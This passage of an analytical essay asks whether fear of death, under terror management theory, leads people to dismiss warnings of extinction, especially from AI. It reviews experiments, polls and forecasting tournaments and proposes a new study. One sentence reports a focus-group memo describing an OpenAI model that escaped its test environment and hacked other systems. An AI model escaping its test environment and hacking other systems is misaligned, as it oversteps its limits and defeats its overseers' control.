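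Under the theory, extinction threatens the 85-year-old for a different reason, which is that symbolic immortality requires people to be around later. Extinction would remove the grandchildren, the nation and the readers of one's books, even if it came a century after one's death. Someone who reads that humanity will soon end is therefore thinking about their own death while losing one of the usual defenses against it.

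If people resist the idea of extinction because they fear for their own lives, young people should resist it more than old people, and only when extinction is expected soon. If they resist it because they would lose symbolic immortality, the date should matter less, and people who expect an afterlife should resist least.

### Belief in a soul

The idea that an afterlife can stand in for a legacy came from earlier experiments. In 2003, Mark Dechesne and his colleagues gave people supposed scientific evidence about life after death. *Hopelessly mortal* (Wisman and Heflick, 2015) reports that people who read that there is an afterlife showed less worldview defense and judged themselves less flatteringly, while people who read that life ends at death showed neither effect. A 2012 paper found the same for atheists, theists and agnostics. It is odd that one essay would reassure a convinced atheist,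 so it may have worked by putting people in a better mood.

In their own experiments, Wisman and Heflick found that a reminder of death lowered hope among people with low self-esteem. Reading an essay that defended the afterlife, or one on medical advances that might make people immortal, prevented this. The 2003 experiments measured worldview defense, which larger studies have mostly failed to reproduce, so the evidence that one kind of immortality replaces another is weak.

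Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to extinction in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*. Participants first answered questions about religion in a survey. Weeks later, the researchers told them the study was about personality and how people evaluate scientific articles, and gave them an article predicting the end of humanity. In Study 1, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted the article less than people who didn't. The table shows the other four studies as Levesque (2016) describes them in *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios*.

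| Study | Participants | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | an unrelated scientific article | soul believers accepted the prediction more, but not the other article |
| 3 | 80 | for some, a questionnaire that brought symbolic immortality to mind | soul believers who filled it in agreed less with the prediction |
| 4 | 144 | a comparison with reminders of death and dental pain | soul believers agreed less after the questionnaire than after either reminder |
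| 5 | 74 | an end 50 to 200 years away | soul belief and the questionnaire still had their effects |

Lifshin and colleagues conclude that belief in a soul protects people against the threat of humanity's end in a way that symbolic immortality doesn't. Believers can accept the end of the world because they expect to outlast it, unless something reminds them of what they would leave behind.

The results are consistent with this, but Study 4 makes it hard to tell how thoughts of death affect beliefs about extinction. The questionnaire made soul believers resist the article, but a reminder of death did not. Levesque mentions no effect of the reminder on people without a firm belief in a soul, who should have resisted most. The questionnaire may also have worked without causing any fear. People who have just thought about the mark they will leave on the world are picturing a future with people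 in it, which could make the end of humanity seem less likely.

Researchers also can't assign people to believe in a soul, and many religions teach that the world will end. A team led by the psychologist Matthew Billet surveyed 1,409 Americans about the end of the world. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* reports that evangelical Protestants and Muslims were the most likely to think a divine force would cause it, and tended to feel more positively about it. Soul believers may therefore have agreed with the article they read in the study because it matched what their religion had taught them. The unrelated article in Study 2 shows that they weren't simply more trusting of science, but it can't rule out this religious explanation.

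People who agreed that the world will end may not have understood this as a prediction of human extinction. A 2023 Salon essay on the history of the idea argues that Christianity made human extinction almost unthinkable, because it gives humanity an essential part in God's plan. A Christian who agrees that the world will end may expect a judgment followed by eternal life.

Study 5 was meant to show that people weren't just worried about their families. Lifshin told Levesque that the longer timeframe meant participants' friends, children and grandchildren would not be killed. But if the end were 50 years away, a 20-year-old would be 70 when it came, and any children they had would be in middle age. A 500-year timeframe would have separated worry about humanity from worry about family much better.

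The studies were also small. If half of the 80 people in Study 3 were soul believers and half of those answered the questionnaire, the comparison is between two groups of 20, with a margin of error of about 0.6 standard deviations. Greenberg co-wrote the paper, and there seems to be no independent replication.

*Literal vs. Symbolic Immortality*, a thesis from North Dakota State University, appears to contradict it. The thesis reports three studies suggesting that symbolic immortality generally protects people better than literal immortality does. After a reminder of death, for example, people searched less for meaning if they had been thinking about the symbolic kind. The two findings are compatible if the threats differ, since a legacy may ease the fear of one's own death but not the fear of human extinction, which would leave no one to remember it.

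### How long will Canada last?

Maxfield and colleagues asked older adults how long they expected to live. Scott (2019), in *Awareness and Athanasia*, asked how long people expected a nation to last. If people hope to live on through their country, reminding them of death should make them expect the country to last longer.

In Study 1, 102 Canadian students wrote about either death or dental pain, filled in two questionnaires as a delay, and then marked how long they thought Canada would exist on a line from 0 to 10,000 years. Scott predicted that writing about death would lengthen the estimates of students who identified strongly with Canada. The planned test was not significant (p = .22), and Scott had recruited fewer students than intended. Scott then compared only the 67 students who identified most and least with Canada, and the thesis summary presents the effect as demonstrated.

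*New study sheds light on the interplay between belief in an afterlife* (Dolan, 2021) describes the series of studies that Scott published with two colleagues. In the first, with 90 students, strongly identified Canadians estimated that their country would last 2,382 years longer if they had received the reminder, a difference of almost a quarter of the scale. A second study, with 116 students, found no effect. The researchers searched the data for an explanation and settled on belief in an afterlife. In four further studies, with 1,012 Americans in total, the reminder lengthened estimates among people who identified strongly with the United States and didn't firmly believe in an afterlife.

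It is reasonable to search for an explanation and then test it on new people. The result agrees with the soul studies, since people who expected no afterlife had more at stake in the country's future. These studies are the closest thing to experiments on denial of a collective death. Still, a country can disappear without anyone dying, and pride may lead a patriot to predict that it will last thousands of years longer. Few people have firm views about the year 7000, so small shifts in mood could change their answers a lot.

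Two other findings are about humanity rather than a nation. Wisman and Heflick cite experiments from 2009 in which a reminder of death made people agree less with essays claiming that humanity isn't making progress. In an experiment presented at a conference in 2024, people watched an apocalyptic, a destructive or a neutral video, and some were also reminded of death. Those who received both the apocalyptic video and the reminder thought of death words most easily, yet they defended their worldview less.

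If thinking about extinction were simply a stronger reminder of death, participants should have defended their culture more. Perhaps people see less point in defending a culture that won't survive. But Many Labs 4 found that reminders of death produced almost no worldview defense, which leaves little for a video to reduce. The result needs a large replication before anyone builds on it.

### Concern for later generations

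Psychologists call the wish to guide and provide for the next generation "generativity". In *Older Adults and the Fear of Death*, Major, Whelton and colleagues (2016) tested whether reminders of death increase generativity. They recruited 179 people aged 60 to 89 from senior centers in Edmonton, all with at least one adult child. One group solved a word search that contained six words related to death, which they were not asked to find. Another answered the two standard questions about their own death, and a third answered questions about dental pain.

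People given the hidden death words scored 80.2 on a generativity scale, compared with 77.7 in the standard questions group and 77.4 in the dental pain group. These scores are adjusted for how generative people were beforehand. The gap of about 2.6 points is a quarter of a standard deviation (p = .025). An overall test of the three groups was not significant (p = .078), and before adjustment the gap was under one point. An earlier experiment led by Maxfield found that hidden death words made older people more concerned for later generations than younger people were.

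Major and colleagues had predicted that only the hidden words would work, because older people may be used to open reminders of death. If they are right, the finding has little to do with warnings of extinction, which are open reminders. Caring about the next generation could also make people either less or more likely to believe such warnings. A devoted grandparent might find extinction too terrible to believe, or might take the warning more seriously than other people do.

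In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people depend on later generations much more than they realize. The "afterlife" of his title is the survival of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. Many activities would then seem pointless. A cancer researcher might give up, since a cure that arrived decades later would help nobody.

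Some of the distress in that case comes from loved ones dying early. Scheffler therefore also imagines that everyone has become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, so that no one else is born but nobody dies early. He thinks people would still lose much of their motivation. Yet people already manage to live with the knowledge that they and everyone they love will die. He concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival.

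Scheffler and terror management theorists both expect people to find extinction disturbing, but for different reasons. According to the theory, people care about the future because it helps them cope with the fear of death. Scheffler thinks they care about it because much of what they do is part of something that continues after them. If the theory is right, reminding people of death should increase their concern about extinction, which Scheffler's argument does not imply.

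Harry Frankfurt, replying in the same book, objects that people value many things for their own sake, and that music and friendship would still be worth having if nobody came after us. This seems right, and it limits the argument to activities that aim at some later result, though these include a good deal of science, politics and parenting. How people would actually react is a question for psychologists.

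Surveys suggest that when people think about human extinction, the loss of future generations is not the first thing that comes to mind. Stefan Schubert and his colleagues used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. The Psychologist reports that most people don't regard the last as uniquely bad until someone prompts them to think about the long term. They may be thinking mainly of the number of deaths, which is nearly the same in both catastrophes. But in five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024, *Beliefs about the end of humanity*) found that people want society to spend much more on preventing extinction.

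### What doesn't carry over from personal death

Everyone dies, so a person who denies their own vulnerability can only dispute when they will die. Human extinction may not happen for a very long time, so someone can reject a prediction of it without deceiving themselves. Estimates of extinction risk also can't be checked against anything like a life table. An actuary can say that a healthy 70-year-old who expects to reach 110 is optimistic, but nobody can say with the same confidence that a 1 percent estimate of extinction risk is too low.

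The wording of the question also matters. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that "existential risk" covers the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential as well as extinction. People could survive such destruction, so someone can sincerely give a low estimate of extinction and a high estimate of existential risk.

People would also need a different way to deny the risk of extinction. In the emotionality experiments, participants could feel safer by claiming a trait linked to a long life. No trait protects anyone from the end of humanity, so people seeking reassurance would have to doubt the prediction or whoever makes it. None of the experiments on denial of vulnerability tested whether a reminder of death makes people more likely to do this.

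Extinction would kill everyone, which could make it more or less frightening than a death that others survive. A parent wouldn't leave children behind, but nobody would remember the parent. People also have another reason to stay calm about a shared danger, because everyone around them is calm. They may be wrong to take this as evidence of safety, but they could do so without being afraid of death.

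Finally, a smoker can quit, but hardly anyone can do much about extinction. Under the terror management health model, this should make denial more likely, because people who see no effective precaution are expected to avoid the subject. Billet's survey, as described in UCI School of Social Ecology's *Apocalypse now*, offers some evidence on how control matters. People who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risks and supported more extreme action, while people who thought God controlled it were less likely to support prevention. Their lower support may be simple logic, since prevention is a waste of money if God has already decided the outcome.

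Because one person has little influence over extinction, being wrong about it also does them little harm. A smoker who wrongly feels safe may die as a result, but one person's mistaken belief about extinction has almost no effect on whether it happens. People can therefore believe whatever they find comforting, or whatever their friends believe. Comforting beliefs aren't always optimistic, though, because nearly one in three people in Billet's survey expected the world to end within their lifetime.

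## Do warnings about extinction from AI make people lower their estimate of the risk?

The available evidence suggests that warnings don't lower people's estimates. In two large experiments, people who read headlines about AI destroying humanity rated AI as more capable of doing so than people who read no headlines did. Nobody seems to have tested whether thinking about one's own death changes the estimate. Forecasters who have spent weeks or months studying the risk still disagree widely, but this seems to be mostly because they disagree about how quickly the world will change.

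### The claim that low estimates are denial

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, writes in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that people usually first react to the topic with "a mix of ridicule, denial and disbelief", and that fear often comes only after long thought. It says people look for a comforting explanation of the warnings, such as that AI companies are hyping their products or that the people who worry about AI are a cult. It adds that people are especially prone to denial about their own death, and alludes to Becker's book.

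The evidence that warnings about extinction from AI make people lower their estimate of the risk is mostly anecdotal. People laughed on camera when someone first raised the subject at the White House. Survivors of the September 11 attacks waited six minutes on average before leaving the towers, and some shut down their computers first. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now warns about it, said he was slow to worry because he "didn't want to think too much about it".

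Bengio's explanation comes closest to describing denial, but he attributes his reaction to ego, saying he found it hard to accept that his life's work might be dangerous. A chemist who learned that their best-known drug caused birth defects might react the same way without feeling in danger.

PauseAI also gives reasons for disbelief that are unrelated to fear. Every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong, and the arguments about AI are technical. Someone who dismisses a warning for these reasons may be mistaken, but isn't necessarily trying to avoid fear.

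In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) use terror management theory to argue that a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book about AI, triggers people's defenses against death and is "likely to be actively dismissed by most members of the public". They cite the 1989 bail experiments as evidence that reminders of death lead people to minimize or reject information about it. But the judges and students in those experiments were setting bail, and received no information about death that they could have rejected.

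Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages on six themes, showed each person four at a time, and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst.

This is useful to a campaigner, but it doesn't show that people dismiss the risk. The method only ranks messages against one another, so someone who thinks AI has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone may still find a message about children more compelling. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked above those about existential risk, although nuclear war should remind people of death at least as strongly. Adults under 25, who have the most years to lose, ranked existential risk fourth of the six themes, while most other groups put it last or second to last. In the polls that Trippenbach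 and colleagues cite, a steady share of about 60 percent say they are concerned about losing control of AI, which is hard to reconcile with most people dismissing the idea.

More recent reports describe people taking at least some warnings about AI seriously. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), based on a pollster's focus groups, recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, then describing an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ending with future catastrophes. Conservatives and liberals both responded well to this order. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people outside the AI companies increasingly hear the warnings as a safety alarm. Neither source measured how likely people think extinction is.

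### What the theory predicts

The parts of terror management theory imply different reactions to a warning about extinction.

| Part of the theory | When | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | right after the warning | people avoid the question |
| Denial of vulnerability | right after the warning | people lower their estimate or expect extinction later |
| Health model | right after the warning | denial occurs mainly among people who think nothing can be done |
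| Worldview defense | some minutes later | people move toward the view that their own group holds |

Someone who expects AI to cause extinction in 300 years has no more reason to fear for their own life than someone who thinks extinction is unlikely. People could therefore deny the threat to themselves by expecting extinction to come later, and an experiment that measures only whether they think AI will ever cause it would not detect this.

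The most plausible version of the claim comes from the health model, because few people think they can do anything about extinction. PauseAI compares taking the danger seriously to being told you have a cancer that can't be treated.

Worldview defense could raise estimates as easily as lower them. Suppose someone's friends all think AI will probably kill everyone, and the person has built a career on preventing it. Their sense of being a valuable person in a meaningful world depends partly on the danger being real, so the theory predicts that thinking about death will make them more convinced of it. It predicts that someone who has built a career on developing AI will become less convinced. If the two kinds of people were equally common, the average estimate wouldn't change, but the disagreement would grow. The theory therefore gives no reason to be more suspicious of low estimates than of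 high ones.

All four predictions assume that a warning makes people think about their own death, but it may not if they find the idea silly. People in denial disbelieve the warning because it frightens them, whereas these people would not be frightened because they disbelieve it. Both groups might laugh at the warning, so laughter doesn't show whether someone is in denial.

Warnings also contain information, such as what a well-known scientist believes, and this should raise people's estimates. The change after a warning is then the sum of two effects:

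change in estimate = rise due to information − fall due to denial

A warning lowers people's estimates of extinction risk only if denial outweighs the information in it. If estimates rise, denial may still have kept them from rising as much as the information justified. A rise is therefore good evidence against the claim that most people reject extinction warnings, but much weaker evidence against the claim that fear of death is holding estimates down to some extent.

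### What people do after reading or hearing a warning

The best direct evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total, mainly to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias and misinformation. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks from AI, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. For consistency, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

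Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing existential harm. The table shows how much higher the ratings were among people who had read the existential headlines. The last column gives p-values corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Experiment | Participants | Scale | Rise in perceived capability | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | 1 to 5 | 0.28 | below .01 |
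| Study 3, June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | 1 to 5 | 0.25 | .01 |
| Study 3, June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | 1 to 10 | 0.31 | .25 |

Concern rose, whereas denial would have lowered it. If ratings on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.2, the rise was a little over 0.2 standard deviations, which is small, but the experiments were large enough to measure it well. With four equal groups, Study 3 had 1,200 people in each, which gives a margin of error of about 0.08 standard deviations for a question that everyone answered.

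The capability question is ambiguous. It asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so someone could give a high rating because AI might be able to destroy humanity, while still believing that it won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this, and in the later studies they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years. The text of their article reports no effect of the existential headlines on that rating for existential risks. Denial should show up most clearly in this rating, and someone could check it because Hoes and Gilardi have published their data.

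In their results, people rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about the same as the impact of immediate risks. Taken literally, this means that the end of humanity would matter no more than a spread of misinformation, and a believer in denial could say that people are refusing to picture it. But people also rated the impact of AI's benefits about the same, so they may have given a high score to anything that sounded important, on a scale that stops at 10.

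The headlines also differ from the reminders of death in terror management experiments. Participants didn't have to describe their own death, and five headlines may not have led many of them to think of it. People who read the alarming headlines may also have guessed what the researchers expected and given higher ratings to match.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience that had a much longer exposure. Nate Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded.

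Among the 89 people whom Kestin and Soares matched across both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Denial should have been easy to see in this group, since they had just heard for an hour that everyone might die, and many were hearing the full argument for the first time.

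The result is still weak evidence about people in general. The audience chose to attend a talk on this subject, and 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

The surveys could also have missed denial among people who answered only the first one. Of the 129 people who answered it, 40 had no matching answers to the second, and they may have included anyone who found the subject unbearable. These 40 people would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 percentage points each to cancel the average rise among the other 89. That is possible but seems unlikely, because only 6 of the 89 lowered theirs at all.

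Another way to look for denial is to ask people why they reject the warnings. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* quotes people who thought pandemics and nuclear war were much more dangerous. It would be odd for people avoiding thoughts of death to bring up nuclear war, though the statement had just mentioned it to them. People may also be unaware of their real reasons, so these answers can't rule denial out.

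Researchers have so far run separate experiments on thoughts of death and on AI risk. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), one of the few recent papers to connect terror management theory with AI, is about AI agents that keep acting for people who have died, and it reports no experiment on risk.

### How much of the gap could denial explain?

Even if thinking about death does lower people's estimates of the risk, the effect may be too small to matter. One way to judge this is to look at how much the estimates differ among people who have studied the risk closely.

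The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Some were experts on the risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to a summary that Hadshar wrote with the Institute, the median expert gave a 12 percent chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13 percent. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which includes extinction but is much broader.

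Percentages are a poor way to compare small chances, because a fall from 12 to 10 percent is minor and a fall from 2.1 to 0.1 percent is enormous. Log-odds avoid this. For a chance *p*, they are:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In log-odds, the experts' estimate is −1.99 and the superforecasters' is −3.83, a gap of 1.84. The gap is the same size for human extinction from any cause, for which *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports estimates of 6 percent from experts and 1 percent from superforecasters.

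To convert an effect from psychology into log-odds, we need to know how much individual forecasters differ. We assume a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, which would put about two-thirds of superforecasters between 0.3 and 14 percent. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would then lower an estimate's log-odds by 0.4. The table shows how the superforecasters' estimates would change if denial had been lowering them, but not the experts', and then stopped.

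| Effect of denial (d) | Shift in log-odds | Superforecasters' median without denial | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.6% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.1% | 22% |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 8.9% | 82% |

The more optimistic readings of the replications and corrected averages allow an effect of about 0.1 or 0.2, which would leave most of the gap unexplained. The average effect in the 2010 meta-analysis, used in the last row, would explain nearly all of it. How much denial could matter therefore depends heavily on whether one believes the older experiments, and the larger replications give good reason not to. All these effects are for other responses to death, mostly worldview defense, because nobody has a reliable estimate for denial.

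The calculation also favors the denial explanation by assuming that the fear of death lowered superforecasters' estimates but not experts'. If the fear lowered both groups' estimates equally, both would be too low, but the gap between them would be the same.

The timing doesn't fit denial either. Denial is supposed to give way to other defenses within minutes, but these forecasters worked for months, through four stages, on a process designed to reward accuracy. They could have felt afraid and briefly denied the risk each time they opened the question, but terror management researchers haven't shown that brief denials add up to a lasting belief.

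### What the forecasters disagreed about

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, to find out why. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were worried experts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes their eight weeks of reading, discussion and forecasting. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent in the worried group and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among the skeptics. The final gap between the groups was 5.3 in log-odds, and a shift of 0.4 is less than a tenth of that.

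The skeptics didn't seem to be avoiding the subject. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant. They could summarize the other side's arguments well, and many thought even their own low estimates were worryingly high. If they had lowered their estimates to feel safe, they presumably wouldn't have found them worrying.

Both groups expected AI to outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with the skeptics putting the chance at 90 percent and the worried group at 88 percent. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant expected this by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Their estimates of the harm AI would do over the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent,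 that AI would have severe effects such as a collapse in population, very low well-being or extinction.

A supporter of terror management theory could see denial in the skeptics' answers, because they accepted a serious risk from AI but put most of it after their own deaths. However, the skeptics based their view on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

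The two explanations have different implications for questions where nobody's life is at stake. If the skeptics expect slow change in general, they should also underestimate harmless kinds of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results of such questions from the 2022 tournament. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent.

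Nobody needs to fear for their life because a computer can do school mathematics. Superforecasters also expected less progress than experts in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making hydrogen cheaply, and in those cases both groups were too optimistic, but superforecasters less so. A general expectation of slow change would produce all of these answers, while fear of death would produce only the low estimates of catastrophe. (Being right about the short term didn't go with either high or low estimates of the long-term risks, so the results don't show which side is right about extinction.)

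Expectations about how fast AI will progress also seem to have a large enough effect. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts for the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI under different assumptions. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, gives a median of 2 percent by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. The difference is 1.7 in log-odds, almost as large as the gap between experts and superforecasters in 2022. A different assumption about the next few years was enough to move the experts' estimates that far, without any change in how they felt about death.

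The Institute found that the two groups barely converged after weeks of argument, and suggests that motives unrelated to evidence may have played a part. Both groups also thought that seeing their peers change their minds would be one of the strongest reasons to change their own. This could reflect group loyalty, as worldview defense implies, or ordinary respect for other people's judgment.

Such motives could affect either side. One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's results pointed out that if people who work on AI safety are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas superforecasters lose little by raising their estimate from 0.1 to 2 percent. In terms of terror management theory, the worried group has a better source of symbolic immortality than the superforecasters do.

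### An experiment that would test it

Researchers could test the claim directly by giving participants the same information about AI while varying how much each participant thinks about their own death.

1. A week beforehand, everyone estimates the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2050 and by 2100. They also rate how much anyone could do to prevent it, and say how likely most of their friends think it is.
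2. At the main session, half write about their own death and half about dental pain.
3. Half of each group then reads a short warning about extinction from AI, and the other half reads an article of the same length about AI in farming.
4. Half of the participants estimate the risk again immediately, and the other half do so after ten minutes of an unrelated task.

The farming article is there because a warning about extinction may also remind the dental-pain group of death, which would hide some of the difference between the groups. Among people who read about farming, only those who wrote about death have been reminded of it. Comparing readers of the two articles also shows how much the warning alone raises estimates.

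A week before the reminder, the experiment measures whether people think extinction can be prevented, so the reminder can't change their belief. If it instead assigned people to hear that a treaty could prevent extinction or that nothing could, anyone who believed in the treaty would have a good reason to lower their estimate, because a danger that governments can prevent is less likely to happen. However, people who think nothing can be done may differ from others in ways that the experiment doesn't measure.

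Participants should give each estimate in the form "1 in X", so that they can distinguish 1 percent from 0.01 percent. They should also estimate the chance of something that wouldn't kill anyone, such as AI doing most office work by 2050. If writing about death lowered that estimate too, people would be doubting AI in general rather than denying a threat to their lives.

According to the theory, people who think nothing can be done should lower their estimates right after writing about death, and lower their estimate for 2050 most, because extinction by then would take more years from their own lives. After ten minutes, people's estimates should instead move toward what their friends believe. If the warning raises estimates and writing about death makes no difference at either time, the claim fails.

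The main test is whether the reminder's effect differs between people who think something can be done and people who don't, so the sample size formula given earlier has to be adjusted. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations that occurs in only one of these groups, researchers would need about 780 people in each combination of writing topic and belief, if the beliefs split the sample evenly. Adjusting for the estimates from the week before can cut this by about half if the two sets of answers correlate at 0.7, because much of the difference between people exists before the experiment. That leaves 400 people in each of four combinations at each of the two times, or 3,200 in total. This is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for a single study. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 12,800.

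Researchers should register all of this in advance, including which people they will exclude. They should also report how many people quit after reading the warning and how many quit after reading the article on farming, because quitting is an easy way to stop thinking about death.
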